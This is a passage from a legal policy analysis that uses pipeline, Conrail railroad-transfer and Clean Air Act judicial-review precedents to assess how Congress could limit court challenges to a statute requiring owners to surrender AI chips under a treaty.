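The D.C. Circuit's *Earth Resources Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1980) shows how much a limit on permitted claims can exclude. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the successor to the Federal Power Commission, had fixed the diameter and pressure of the pipeline's Alaskan section. The State of Alaska and an energy company complained that FERC had not required detailed supporting exhibits or considered all the relevant factors. They also wanted a separate impact statement on pressure and capacity. The court dismissed the case without deciding whether any of these complaints was justified. It treated the complaints about evidence and relevant factors as challenges to the order's reasonableness, which Congress had barred courts from reviewing. It read the ban on impact-statement claims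 just as broadly.

The court did consider whether FERC had denied the challengers due process, but it rejected the claim. It held that the Constitution does not protect Alaska's hope of developing a petrochemical industry as a liberty or property interest, and that a general policy decision does not call for the kind of hearing required in an individual case.

Chip owners would have a better constitutional argument than Alaska had, because they own the chips. A lab would also have a stronger claim to a hearing if the agency classified its particular servers as a covered cluster.

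Of all the pipeline statutes, the one Congress passed in 2004 to try to revive the gas project comes closest to simply choosing a court. Its review clause, the U.S. Code's *§720e. Judicial review* (2020), gives the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction, sets a 60-day deadline and requires expedited treatment. It does not restrict the arguments, so a challenger may still rely on the APA, NEPA or the Endangered Species Act. In 2009 Congress widened the clause to cover permits and other decisions under any law relating to the project.

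No pipeline has carried North Slope gas to the other states under either statute. Faster court review could not remove the main obstacles, which were the project's cost and cheaper gas elsewhere.

### Mountain Valley and section 324

The Mountain Valley Pipeline carries natural gas 303 miles from West Virginia to Virginia. FERC authorised it in 2017, but the builders also needed approvals from other federal agencies. The Natural Gas Act already sent challenges to those approvals to a single court, the Fourth Circuit, the federal court of appeals for both states, but this did not speed up the project. According to Solicitor General Prelogar's *Federal Respondents' Response in Support of Emergency Application to Vacate Stays* (2023), the Fourth Circuit had ruled against the agencies in every case it decided on the merits. The same three judges had heard most of the cases. Sending all challenges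 to one court helps the government only if that court tends to agree with it, or at least rules quickly.

By mid-2023 the pipeline was roughly 94 percent complete, according to the company, and agencies were on their third round of some approvals. Congress then added section 324 to the Fiscal Responsibility Act, the law that ended that year's standoff over the federal debt ceiling. *Supreme Court rules in favor of Mountain Valley Pipeline* (2023) describes the section as a concession to Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia. President Biden signed the Act on 3 June 2023.

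Section 324 ratified every existing federal approval "notwithstanding any other provision of law" and directed agencies to keep those approvals in force. It gave the Army 21 days to issue the permits still needed for water crossings. It also removed all courts' jurisdiction to review approvals needed to build and start up the pipeline, even in pending cases. The exception was for claims that section 324 was invalid or that an agency had exceeded its authority under it, and only the D.C. Circuit could hear those.

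On 5 June the company asked the Fourth Circuit to dismiss the pending cases, and the government did the same on 14 June. Without first ruling on those motions, the court stayed construction in one case at 5 p.m. on 10 July, hours before the government's response was due, and stayed an approval in another the next morning. Each order was one sentence long, and neither mentioned section 324. The court scheduled argument for 27 July. The company had said it had to resume work by 26 July to finish that year.

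On 14 July the company asked the Supreme Court to lift the stays. The justices did so on 27 July, without giving reasons, while the Fourth Circuit was hearing the argument. The Congressional Research Service's *Mountain Valley Pipeline Litigation Tests Congress's Power to Limit Federal Court Jurisdiction* (2023) points out that the order neither settled whether section 324 was constitutional nor required the Fourth Circuit to dismiss the cases.

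The Fourth Circuit dismissed the challenges anyway on 11 August, 69 days after Biden signed the Act. In the court's opinion, *Appalachian Voices v. United States Department of the Interior* (2023), Judge James Wynn held that the hearing had been proper because a federal court can always decide whether it has jurisdiction. He then gave two separate grounds for dismissal: Congress had ratified the approvals, which left no live dispute, and had also taken away the court's jurisdiction.

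The exception gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over any "claim" that section 324 was invalid. The environmental groups argued that "claim" meant a new lawsuit, so the Fourth Circuit could still hear their constitutional argument, which they had raised only in answer to a motion to dismiss. Wynn held that the word covers any argument. A chip statute could avoid this dispute by referring to arguments and defences as well as claims.

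The Act and the Supreme Court's order cleared the way for construction within 54 days, but the company took over ten more months to finish the pipeline. It missed its end-of-year target, and the pipeline entered service on 14 June 2024.

Section 324 contained no separate ban on temporary relief, perhaps because a court without jurisdiction has no power to grant any. Work still stopped for 17 days while the Fourth Circuit considered whether it had jurisdiction. That stoppage was a week longer than the first stage of the timetable for chips.

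### *Klein*, *Patchak* and *Bank Markazi*

The Wilderness Society's *Petitioner's Opposition to Federal Respondents' Motion to Dismiss* (2023) described section 324 as "tailored to mandate victory" for the pipeline in four pending lawsuits. It argued that although Congress may write laws, Article III of the Constitution gives courts the power to decide cases.

The argument starts from *United States v. Klein* (1872). A Civil War statute let people recover the proceeds of property the government had seized, provided they had not aided the rebellion. The Supreme Court had held that a presidential pardon counted as proof of loyalty. While Klein's claim was on appeal, Congress passed a law that treated accepting a pardon as evidence of disloyalty, unless the claimant had disclaimed taking part in the rebellion. The law also required courts to dismiss claims based on pardons for lack of jurisdiction.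 The Court refused to apply it, reasoning that Congress had no power to change the effect of a pardon and could not do so indirectly by manipulating the courts' jurisdiction.

Later decisions read *Klein* narrowly. In *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), victims of Iranian-sponsored terrorism were trying to collect court judgments from the assets of Iran's central bank. Congress passed a statute making those assets available in that one case, identified by docket number. The Court upheld the statute, reasoning that Congress may change the law that governs a pending case, even if the change determines who wins, as long as it leaves the courts to apply the new law.

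*Patchak v. Zinke* (2018) left more doubt. David Patchak was challenging the government's decision to take land into trust for a Native American tribe when Congress required courts to dismiss any suit relating to that land. Six justices upheld the statute, four of them because they thought that removing jurisdiction is itself a change in the law. Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor relied instead on the government's immunity from suit, and Sotomayor added that courts should be very sceptical of a statute that only removes jurisdiction over a single proceeding. Chief Justice Roberts and two others dissented because they thought Congress had decided Patchak's case itself. The broad argument for removing jurisdiction therefore had the support of only four justices, and the three dissenters and Sotomayor rejected it.

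Prelogar replied that section 324 was more general than the law in *Patchak*. It covered a category of cases, including future ones and several already pending in the D.C. Circuit, and left judges to decide which cases belonged to it. Congress clearly controls pipeline permits and the jurisdiction of the lower courts, unlike the pardons in *Klein*.

The reply is only partly convincing, because the category consisted of suits over one pipeline. Her separate ratification argument was stronger. As Wynn noted, Justice Breyer and the three dissenters in *Patchak* seemed to accept that Congress can ratify an agency's action and leave courts to apply the new standard.

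Two of the Fourth Circuit judges agreed to dismiss but wrote separately to object. Judge Roger Gregory quoted Justice Rutledge's dissent in *Yakus* and said that Congress had made the court "an accessory to its deeds". Judge Stephanie Thacker asked whether Congress could now take cases away from any court whose rulings it disliked.

A chip statute would be easier to defend if it applied to every owner and Congress passed it before anyone sued. *Klein*, *Patchak* and the Mountain Valley dispute all concerned laws that disposed of pending cases. A chip statute would face the same objection if a court suspended chip orders and Congress then withdrew that court's jurisdiction. *Klein* may also limit what Congress can do even before anyone sues. Congress cannot change what the Fifth Amendment requires, any more than it could change the effect of a pardon, so courts would probably ignore a clause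 telling them to find that surrendering chips is not a taking.

### Landowners on the route

The environmental groups were trying to protect rivers and forests, mostly on land they did not own. Cletus and Beverly Bohon's position was closer to a chip owner's, because the pipeline company wanted to take part of their land. The Natural Gas Act lets a company with a FERC certificate use eminent domain. The Bohons and other landowners sued in a federal district court in 2020, arguing that this arrangement was unconstitutional.

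The landowners had sued in the wrong court. The Natural Gas Act requires anyone challenging a certificate to ask FERC for a rehearing and then petition a court of appeals, whose jurisdiction becomes exclusive once it receives the agency's record. Other opponents had done this, and the D.C. Circuit received the record in 2018. In *Bohon v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Judge Walker (2024) held that no district court could hear a challenge to the certificate after that, even from landowners who had taken no part in the earlier case.

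The D.C. Circuit had first reached this result in 2022. The Supreme Court made it reconsider after *Axon v. FTC* (2023), which let companies bring some constitutional challenges to agency proceedings in district court. Walker saw no conflict with *Axon*, because the Natural Gas Act expressly made the court of appeals' jurisdiction exclusive. FERC and the company also argued that section 324 barred the suit, but the court did not need to decide whether it did or whether section 324 was valid. After four years of litigation, the Bohons had no ruling on their constitutional argument.

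If a chip statute used the same wording, a cloud company's petition against a general rule could prevent every small lab from challenging the rule's legality in district court, including labs that had never heard of the petition. Those labs could presumably still claim compensation. The risk would be smaller if the agency sent each owner a separate order, because a petition against one order would not affect jurisdiction over the others.

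### Approving a project and limiting review

In the pipeline statutes, Congress limited the lawsuits that opponents could bring. In most cases it also approved the project directly, which removed the legal basis for those lawsuits.

| Statute | Court | Filing deadline | Claims still allowed | Did Congress approve the project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-Alaska oil, 1973 | Any federal district court with proper venue, then only the Supreme Court | 60 days | Invalidity of the section, constitutional rights, excess of authority | Yes |
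| Alaska gas, 1976 | D.C. Circuit | 60 days | Mainly constitutional rights and excess of authority | Yes, by a later joint resolution |
| Alaska gas, 2004 | D.C. Circuit | 60 days | Any | No |
| Mountain Valley, 2023 | D.C. Circuit | None | Invalidity of the section, excess of authority | Yes |

In Alaska, Congress's approval of the pipeline was probably the main reason the litigation ended. The D.C. Circuit had stopped the pipeline because of the width limit, and once Congress relaxed that limit, the injunction had no basis. Congress also ended environmental review, which disposed of the claims the court had left open. If section 203(d) had only moved the case to another court, the groups could have raised all their arguments again.

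In the Mountain Valley case, the Fourth Circuit treated ratification as enough reason to dismiss. The limits on jurisdiction may have helped persuade the Supreme Court to lift the stays, but the Court did not explain its order. The clearest effect of those limits was to take the constitutional question away from judges who had repeatedly ruled against the pipeline.

*Earth Resources* and *Bohon* are better evidence of what limits on review do alone, because the limits held in both cases without a special act approving the disputed decision. In *Earth Resources*, Congress had approved a gas pipeline but not the diameter or pressure that FERC later chose, and the limit on which claims challengers could bring protected those choices. In *Bohon*, the court relied only on the older Natural Gas Act, under which FERC, not Congress, had approved the project. Neither case shows how much time the limits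 saved.

For chips, Congress could do the equivalent of approving the project by writing the threshold and the duty to surrender into the statute. An owner could not then challenge the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents as arbitrary under the APA, which covers agencies, not Congress. Disputes would mostly be about the Constitution and whether a particular cluster exceeded the threshold. Congress could go further and ratify the agency's register of covered clusters, as it ratified the Mountain Valley permits.

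Ratification by Congress would be riskier for chip surrender orders than it was for pipelines. The pipeline acts gave companies permission they wanted, and the main challengers were third parties whose claims rested on statutes that Congress could amend. A chip owner's strongest claims would rest on the Constitution, and ratification cannot cure a constitutional defect. Ratifying a list of particular owners' clusters would also raise again the objection in *Patchak* that Congress was deciding individual cases. Setting a threshold by statute would avoid that objection, but Congress would have to pass another act whenever the treaty's threshold changed.

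## The forced transfer of bankrupt railroads to Conrail

In the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act of 1973* (the "Rail Act"), Congress forced private owners to transfer track, yards and trains to a new company, Conrail, and sent the disputes to a single Special Court. That makes it a closer match for a chip surrender order than the pipeline statutes, which gave companies permission to build, or the price-control statutes.

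By 1973, eight major railroads in the Northeast and Midwest were bankrupt. The largest, Penn Central, lost $851 million between June 1970 and the end of 1973. It could hardly shut down, because more than a fifth of the freight cars loaded in the United States ran over its 20,000 miles of track, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974). Existing bankruptcy law offered no way to combine several railroads into one smaller system or to supply the federal money that system would need.

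### From plan to transfer

Congress created two bodies. The United States Railway Association (USRA), a government corporation, would decide which lines to keep. Conrail, legally a private company, would run them and pay the old owners mostly in its own shares. The Act set a time limit for every step except the last:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| USRA submits a Final System Plan to Congress | 570 days from 2 January 1974, when the Act became law (originally 450) |
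| Either house of Congress may reject the plan | 60 days of continuous session |
| USRA delivers the plan to the Special Court | 90 days after the plan takes effect (later fixed at 12 March 1976) |
| Conrail deposits its shares and other payment with the court | 10 days after delivery |
| The court orders the transfer | 10 days after the deposit |
| The court decides whether the payment was fair | None |

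Section 303, now in the U.S. Code as *Valuation and conveyance of rail properties*, required the Special Court to order the trustees who ran the bankrupt railroads to convey the property "forthwith". It also provided that the conveyances "shall not be restrained or enjoined by any court". A clause in the Senate's bill might have let the court refuse an unfair transfer, but House and Senate negotiators removed it.

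Section 209, now in the U.S. Code under the title *Judicial review*, limited the courts' review of the plan to the value of the property and of what the owners received for it. An owner could argue that a rail yard was worth more than Conrail had paid, but not that USRA should have left the yard out of the plan.

A judicial panel that normally combines related lawsuits from different districts chose the Special Court's three members. It could not pick a judge already handling one of the railroad bankruptcies. It chose appeals judges Henry Friendly and Carl McGowan and district judge Roszel Thomsen.

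Congress also had the property transferred to Conrail free of most liens. Where a railroad had leased locomotives or bought them on credit, Conrail took over the payments, and the lender could not treat the transfer as a default. A chip statute could use similar wording to stop lenders from calling in loans when servers are transferred.

The Rail Act did not need to bar defences to enforcement, because a court ordered the transfer and judges already supervised the trustees who had to obey the order.

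### Two courts, two answers

The transfer covered only railroads that stayed in the scheme. Congress made staying in the default, so a railroad remained if its bankruptcy court failed to decide. It could leave if the court found within 120 days that the railroad could recover by ordinary means and that the public would be better served that way, or found within 180 days that the Rail Act's process was unfair to the railroad. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 45—Railroads*, anyone appealing had 10 days to go to the Special Court, which had 80 days to rule, and no one could appeal further.

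Two railroads, the Erie Lackawanna and the Boston & Maine, left the process because their courts thought the railroads could recover. In 1975 Congress allowed trustees to ask their courts to reconsider, and the Erie Lackawanna's lines ended up in Conrail.

Penn Central's investors sued before the plan was ready. Connecticut General Insurance and other bondholders sued in Philadelphia, while Penn Central's parent company and the trustee of the New Haven Railroad, another large creditor, sued in Washington. They could use ordinary district courts because they were challenging the statute itself, and Congress had given the Special Court exclusive power only over proceedings "with respect to the final system plan". With the parties' consent, the Washington suits moved to Philadelphia, where three judges heard all the cases together.

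The investors made two main arguments under the Fifth Amendment. They said Conrail shares were not adequate payment for a railroad. They also said the Act forced Penn Central to keep running unprofitable trains until the transfer, which used up assets that would otherwise go to its creditors.

In *Connecticut Gen. Ins. Corp. v. United States Ry. Ass'n* (Judge Aldisert, 1974), the panel held on 25 June that the first argument was premature, because the bankruptcy court, Congress and the Special Court all had to act before anyone lost a railroad. But it accepted the second argument, because it thought the Act left investors no way to recover their interim losses. It declared parts of the statute invalid and forbade USRA to deliver a plan to the Special Court.

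The no-injunction clause did not prevent this because it protected only "conveyances", and the judges had blocked an earlier step that every conveyance depended on. A similar clause in a chip statute might protect the transfer of servers but still let a judge stop the agency from completing its register of clusters.

Meanwhile, three bankruptcy courts had found the Act's process unfair, and those rulings went to the Special Court. Judge Friendly (1974), in *In re Penn Central Transportation*, reversed them on 30 September, 33 days after oral argument ended. His court concluded that investors could recover any losses later, while the Philadelphia judges had decided the opposite three months before. It then put its order on hold until the Supreme Court resolved the conflict. Congress had created the Special Court to avoid such conflicts, but had not given it every case that could raise the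 question.

### Why the Supreme Court let the transfer proceed

The justices heard argument on 23 October 1974 and reversed the Philadelphia ruling on 16 December by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, disagreed that the dispute over the transfer was premature. The Special Court's ruling had removed one of the obstacles, and the Act now led "inexorably" to a transfer that everyone agreed would be irreversible in practice. If the courts waited for the final plan, they would have to rule in haste or after the transfer.

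Brennan treated the Rail Act as a bankruptcy law. Courts could already impose a reorganisation on objecting creditors, provided the creditors received the full value of their claims. Congress had gone further by requiring the transfer before any court had found the payment adequate. The Court upheld the no-injunction clause because owners could later sue the government for any shortfall.

He also rejected the argument that owners were entitled to a hearing before the transfer, because waiting for courts to review the terms might delay it until it was too late to save the railroads. The investors also had only the price at stake, since they did not want to keep their property and were complaining that the Act stopped them from disposing of it sooner.

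The Court did not treat the no-injunction clause as absolute. Friendly and Brennan suggested that the Special Court might still refuse to order a transfer that clearly violated the Constitution. Brennan thought this possibility was mostly theoretical, because the Special Court would have only days to consider it.

Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, accused Congress of sanctioning a "fraudulent conveyance", the legal term for moving assets out of creditors' reach. Creditors had no vote on the plan, and a judge would review its fairness only after the property had been transferred. Douglas correctly predicted that Conrail's shares would be a token payment, reasoning that the new company would inherit most of the old railroads' problems. He also thought that Congress had implicitly ruled out a later suit for any shortfall, and Justice Potter Stewart dissented mainly on that ground.

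The investors thus had a Supreme Court ruling on the statute more than 15 months before they lost the property. The Philadelphia injunction probably did not delay the programme, because USRA's plan was not due until the following July. A chip programme would not have that much time, because the draft treaty allows 120 days for consolidating the chips, and the Supreme Court ruled 348 days after the Act became law.

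### The transfer on 1 April 1976

USRA finished its *Final System Plan* (1975) on 26 July 1975, the last day allowed, and neither house of Congress rejected it. On 5 February 1976, eight weeks before the transfer, Congress closed the gap that had let investors sue in Philadelphia by giving the Special Court exclusive jurisdiction over constitutional challenges to the Act and over suits to stop or undo anything USRA did. The court could not hear these cases until after the transfer "except as the Constitution may require". Anyone challenging USRA's conduct had to show "reckless or deliberate disregard" of the law, but that test did not apply to constitutional challenges to the Act itself. The Special Court could also halt proceedings in any other court except the Supreme Court.

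Congress set 12 March as the date for delivering the plan. The two ten-day periods that followed ended on 1 April, when the railroads' property passed to Conrail.

Only the final stage of the transfer was therefore quick. Lawmakers allowed 20 days between delivery and the court's order, but the transfer came 27 months after the Act. Most of that time went to deciding which lines to keep, and Congress extended the timetable more than once. The limits on litigation kept the courts from adding further delay but could not speed up the planning.

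For chips, the comparable work would be finding the clusters and deciding where each should go. A statutory threshold would avoid much of the work USRA did, because no one would have to judge which chips were worth keeping, but the agency would still need to know who owned them.

### The argument over the price

The dispute over money began almost at once. At a hearing on 19 April 1976, Penn Central's trustees asked the Special Court to make Conrail place money with an escrow agent (Judge Friendly, 1976, *Trustees of the Property of Penn Central Transportation Company v. Consolidated Rail*).

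The main question was what the property was worth on the day of the transfer. In *Proposed Settlement of Penn Central Litigation*, a memorandum for President Carter, Eizenstat and White (1980) reported that the government's opening figure for Penn Central's share was about $500 million and the company's was about $12 billion. A railroad that loses money every year is hard to value. A study for Penn Central's trustees had valued its assets at $13.6 billion in continued railroad use but $3.5 billion if someone broke up the system and sold it for other purposes.

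The Special Court urged the two sides to settle in October 1977, but Penn Central was still bankrupt, so serious talks did not start until early 1979. By November 1980 the case was costing the government about $20 million a year, and its lawyers did not expect a final judgment until the mid-1980s. Three days after the briefing memorandum for President Carter, the parties announced a settlement of $1.46 billion, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *1980 Briefing for President Carter on the Proposed Penn Central Settlement*. With interest since 1976, that came to about $2.1 billion.

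Congress had expected Conrail to support itself and its shares to cover most of the price, with USRA adding up to $500 million in guaranteed debt. But Conrail kept losing money, and by 1980 its shares were worthless. Under a safeguard Congress had added in 1976, set out in the U.S. Code's *Certificates of value*, the federal government had to pay the difference, which it did in cash.

The slow litigation also put Penn Central at risk of being underpaid. The certificates earned 8 percent a year, and the government could wait until the end of 1987 to redeem them. Eizenstat and White's background papers warned that investors would pay much less than face value for them on those terms, so even a correct valuation might leave Penn Central with less than the Constitution required. That was one reason to settle and pay early. The government also took over Penn Central's Conrail shares, partly so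 that another restructuring would not start a second valuation case.

Penn Central had supplied about 80 percent of the property, but the smaller railroads kept litigating. The Special Court ruled on their claims in *Matter of Valuation Proceedings, Etc* (1981) and reconsidered parts of the dispute in January 1982. In 1983, seven years after the transfer, it issued its *Opinion on Valuation of the Central Railroad of New Jersey*. Congress had set no deadline for the valuation, though it had originally given the losing side only five days to appeal to the Supreme Court.

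Chips would probably be easier to value than railroads, since chips have market prices and most railroads do not. But a treaty that restricted what owners could do with their chips might sharply lower the price, and one that stopped new production might raise it. Owners and the government would then argue over whether to use the price from before or after the treaty was announced.

### How chip owners differ from the railroads

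The railroads were insolvent and already in court, so Congress could rely on its bankruptcy power. Brennan expressly avoided deciding whether payment in shares would be valid if the Rail Act were simply a law for taking property. Most cloud companies and universities are solvent, so Congress would need another power, such as eminent domain, to take their chips. It could not assume that a court would accept payment in shares of the company that ran the new facilities.

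The owners' wishes matter even more. Brennan could treat the dispute as one about money because the investors wanted to leave the railroad business. A university lab would want to keep its servers, and a start-up that lost them for a year might fail before it could collect a judgment. Both could argue that, unlike Penn Central's investors, they have an interest in keeping their hardware, and therefore in a hearing before the transfer. The argument would be weaker for a company that kept remote access to its chips, and weaker still for a large data centre that stayed in private hands under inspection.

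The government also knew which railroads were involved. Penn Central alone had 94 percent of the track mileage of the six bankrupt railroads in the scheme in 1974. Trustees ran the companies under judges' supervision, and the railway lines could not be hidden. The Special Court could order the whole transfer within ten days because USRA had already told it what to transfer and from whom. A court dealing with thousands of chip clusters, some of them undeclared, would face disputes over ownership and chip counts that the Rail Act's timetable allowed no time to resolve.

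The track could also change owners without anyone moving it. Conrail needed deeds, and Congress let people authorised by the bankruptcy courts sign them for the trustees. A court could transfer title to a lab's chips in the same way, but someone would still have to unplug the servers and move them to another building.

Finally, the track and trains survived the transfer, as chips would if an order moved them without destroying them. The Rail Act therefore best supports an order that covers a few large, known data centres and leaves their hardware intact. For those owners, Congress could plausibly set a fixed transfer date and hold the hearing on price later, if it also gave the courts time to rule on the statute before the transfer.

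## Clean Air Act section 307(b) and disputes over the right court

Congress closed the gap in the Special Court's jurisdiction with a single amendment. A similar problem under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, has lasted for decades. Section 307(b) divides challenges to Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decisions between the D.C. Circuit and the regional courts of appeals. The division depends partly on the agency's reasons for its decision, so the two sides can litigate for years over which court should hear the case. A chip statute that divided cases in the same way would make the same disputes likely.

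### The route for a challenge

Under section 307, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Administrative proceedings and judicial review* (2015), a challenger has to work through up to three questions:

1. Does the action apply nationwide? The section gives examples, such as national air quality standards, and adds any other "nationally applicable" regulation or final action. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear these challenges.
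2. If the action is local or regional, is it "based on a determination of nationwide scope or effect"? If not, the challenge belongs in the court of appeals for that region. EPA's approval of one state's pollution plan is a typical example.
3. If it does rest on such a determination, has the head of EPA, the Administrator, published a finding that it does? With that finding, the case goes to the D.C. Circuit. Without it, the case stays in the region.

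Challengers have 60 days to file after notice of the action appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices. If a petition relies solely on grounds that arose after the 60 days, a new 60-day period runs from when they arose. Under a chip statute with the same wording, a start-up that bought its first cluster two years after the rule might argue that the purchase gave it new grounds, but the text does not settle whether it would.

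Section 307(b)(2) bars courts in civil or criminal enforcement cases from reviewing an EPA action that could have been challenged under these rules, so defendants cannot use the action's invalidity as a defence.

The limits on temporary relief are much weaker. Asking EPA to reconsider a rule neither suspends it nor extends the time to sue. If EPA must reconsider because someone raises an important objection that they could not practicably have raised earlier, the Administrator or a court may suspend the rule for up to three months. That cap applies only to suspensions during reconsideration, and a court reviewing the rule itself can suspend it until the case ends. The section bans stays and injunctions outright only in cases about a special scheme of penalties for polluters who fail to comply.

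In 1977, Congress doubled the deadline from 30 days to 60 and added the exception for nationwide determinations, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Administrative proceedings and judicial review*. The exception grew out of a suggestion by EPA's general counsel, William Frick, who argued that some decisions about single states rested on general findings much like national standards, and that the D.C. Circuit should review those too. The Environmental Law Reporter's *High Court Rules All Final EPA Action Under Clean Air Act Reviewable* (1980) called the choice of court "a matter of chronic dispute". At that time, litigants were mostly arguing over whether a case belonged in a court of appeals or a district court. The Supreme Court largely resolved that question in *Harrison v. PPG Industries* (1980) by reading the courts of appeals' jurisdiction broadly.

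### *Adamo Wrecking* and the limits of a bar on defences

The Supreme Court considered the bar on enforcement defences in a case about a demolition in Detroit. A grand jury had indicted the Adamo Wrecking Company for violating EPA's "National Emission Standard for Asbestos". The rule required demolition firms to wet and remove asbestos insulation before tearing down a large building, but it did not limit how much asbestos could escape. Nobody had challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit within the deadline.

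Adamo was indicted for violating an "emission standard," and it argued that a rule about working methods was not one. The district judge agreed and dismissed the case. An appeals court reinstated it, reasoning that the rule counted as an emission standard because EPA had labeled it one, unless the D.C. Circuit had set the rule aside.

In the Supreme Court's *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), Justice William Rehnquist wrote for a five-justice majority that sided with the company. Congress had attached unusually harsh consequences to emission standards: a violator could go to prison without prior warning from EPA and could not contest the standard at trial. Rehnquist concluded that Congress must have meant a particular kind of rule, and that EPA could not turn some other rule into an emission standard by calling it one. He distinguished *Yakus*, the wartime price-control case, because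 the 1942 Act had clearly covered everything the Price Administrator did under the relevant sections. He also relied on the principle that courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Rehnquist decided that an emission standard had to be a measurable limit, because the Act required EPA to set each one at a safe "level".

Rehnquist tried to keep the ruling narrow. A criminal court could decide only whether the rule was "on its face" an emission standard, not whether EPA had followed the right procedure or had enough evidence.

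Justice Potter Stewart, writing for three dissenters, rejected the distinction. He argued that deciding whether a rule is of the kind Congress authorised means deciding whether the agency exceeded its powers. That is an ordinary part of judicial review, so section 307(b)(2) had forbidden it. He also objected that, because the D.C. Circuit's jurisdiction covered emission standards, challenges to the asbestos rule would have to go to other courts if the rule was not one. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented separately. He agreed that Adamo could raise the argument but thought it was wrong, because asbestos emissions cannot be measured in numbers. Six justices therefore allowed the defence, but only five thought it succeeded.

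While the case was pending, Congress widened the D.C. Circuit's jurisdiction to cover any "emission standard or requirement" for hazardous pollutants. The same argument would probably fail today, because defendants cannot raise a challenge that could have been brought in the court of appeals.

A chip statute could easily repeat the original mistake. Suppose it barred defences only against "consolidation orders", and the agency used one to make a university install monitoring software on servers that would stay where they were. When the government sought penalties, the university could argue that this was not a consolidation order. It might also sue in a district court, arguing that the named court had no jurisdiction. *Adamo* would help the university less in a dispute over the chip count, because an order with the wrong count would still look valid on its face.

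### Justice Powell and short notice

Justice Lewis Powell joined the majority but added that the bar might be unconstitutional, a question Adamo had not raised. Firms had 30 days to sue, and the only notice they were sure to get was in the Federal Register. Powell thought it "totally unrealistic" to assume that more than a fraction of those affected would hear of a rule that way, especially "small contractors scattered across the country". He suggested that *Yakus* might not apply, because environmental protection, however important, was not an emergency comparable to wartime mobilisation. The majority also noted in a footnote that small businesses could protect themselves only by reading the Federal Register every day and suing in Washington at once.

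Doubling the deadline to 60 days only partly addressed Powell's concern, because an extra month does not help an owner who never hears of a rule. The concern would apply strongly to a chip rule with a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Unlike cloud companies, a biology department with three servers has no lawyers following the Federal Register. Congress could reduce the risk by starting the 60 days for an individual order when the owner receives it. Owners whom the agency had not yet found could then still sue later, which is hard to avoid if they are to be treated fairly.

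### The refineries and the state plans

EPA has often issued many similar decisions in a single document. The Supreme Court made its main rulings on which court should hear a challenge in two disputes that arose from three such documents. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Clarifies Who Can Hear Challenges to Clean Air Act Actions* (2025) describes how both disputes developed.

*EPA v. Calumet Shreveport Refining* concerned the requirement that transport fuel contain a certain amount of renewable fuel. Small refineries can ask EPA for an exemption if the requirement would cause them "disproportionate economic hardship". In April and June 2022, EPA denied 105 of these requests for the same two reasons. It interpreted the phrase to cover only hardship caused by complying with the requirement, and it concluded that compliance caused no such hardship because every refinery could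 pass the cost on to its customers.

EPA announced that only the D.C. Circuit could review the denials. Some refineries sued there, but others filed in six regional circuits. Five of those courts dismissed the cases or transferred them to the D.C. Circuit. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, kept its cases and ruled against EPA. In July 2023, before that ruling, EPA denied 26 more requests. Refineries again filed in more than one regional circuit, according to a list of cases compiled by Growth Energy (2024), a biofuel trade group.

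*Oklahoma v. EPA* concerned state plans for reducing ozone. The Good Neighbor provision required each plan to address pollution that drifts into other states. In February 2023, EPA rejected 21 states' plans in one notice. States and companies challenged 12 of the rejections in regional courts, and EPA again tried to move the cases to Washington. The Fourth, Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits refused. The Eighth Circuit (2023) did so in a three-sentence order that gave no reasons. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Oklahoma and Utah, agreed with EPA and transferred its cases.

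### The Supreme Court's test

The Supreme Court decided both cases on 18 June 2025, in opinions by Justice Clarence Thomas. It overturned both lower courts' rulings because the Fifth Circuit had kept cases that belonged in the D.C. Circuit, and the Tenth Circuit had transferred cases it should have kept. The vote was 7–2 in *Calumet*. In *Oklahoma* it was 8–0, with Justice Samuel Alito taking no part, according to SCOTUSblog's *Oklahoma v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

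Before applying the test, a court has to identify the action under review. Thomas held that it must look at how the statute describes the agency's task and ignore how the agency groups its decisions. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to act on each refinery's petition, so each of the 105 denials was a separate action, even though EPA had announced them in two notices. For the same reason, the rejection of each state's plan was a separate action.

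The court then asks, as the first of two steps, whether the action applies throughout the country on its face. A denial that affects one refinery does not, nor does the rejection of one state's plan.

If the action is local or regional, the court asks whether it rests on a nationwide determination. A determination is any justification the agency gives. It has nationwide scope if it applies across the country as a matter of law, and nationwide effect if it does so in practice, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Clarifies Framework for Determining Venue in Clean Air Act Litigation* (2025) explains. Almost every federal decision rests partly on such reasoning, if only because the agency has to interpret a national statute, so Thomas required the determination to be the main reason for the action. It is not the main reason if the agency also relied heavily on detailed local facts, or if the main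 reason is open to debate. Courts decide this without deferring to EPA, but the exception applies only if EPA has published a finding that the action rests on a nationwide determination.

The refineries' cases belonged in the D.C. Circuit because EPA's two general reasons were almost enough to decide every request. EPA had looked at individual refineries only to confirm that it had no reason to treat any of them differently. The cases over state plans belonged in the regional circuits because EPA had rejected each plan only after examining that state's own evidence, even though it had used common models and a common threshold for all of them.

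Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, dissented in *Calumet*. He would have applied the exception only where the Clean Air Act tells EPA to make a nationwide determination, and nothing in the Act requires one for a refinery's hardship request. He warned that the majority's test "promises protracted and expensive venue litigation" (Inside EPA, *High Court’s Clean Air Act Venue Test Sows Confusion, Dissenters Say*, 2025). Thomas replied that Gorsuch's reading would leave the exception with almost nothing to cover. He did not really deny that the majority's test would be hard to apply, and called this "a problem for Congress".

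Gorsuch's approach would have been easier to use, since a judge could answer the question by reading the statute. The majority's test requires a judge to read the agency's explanation, which may run to hundreds of pages, and decide which part mattered most. It also gives agencies a reason to say as little as possible about individual cases. Lawyers at Holland & Knight advised that if EPA wants a case heard in the D.C. Circuit, its reasoning should be generic: "the more like boilerplate, the better" (Pilchen, Kriha and colleagues (2025), in *Up in the Air*).

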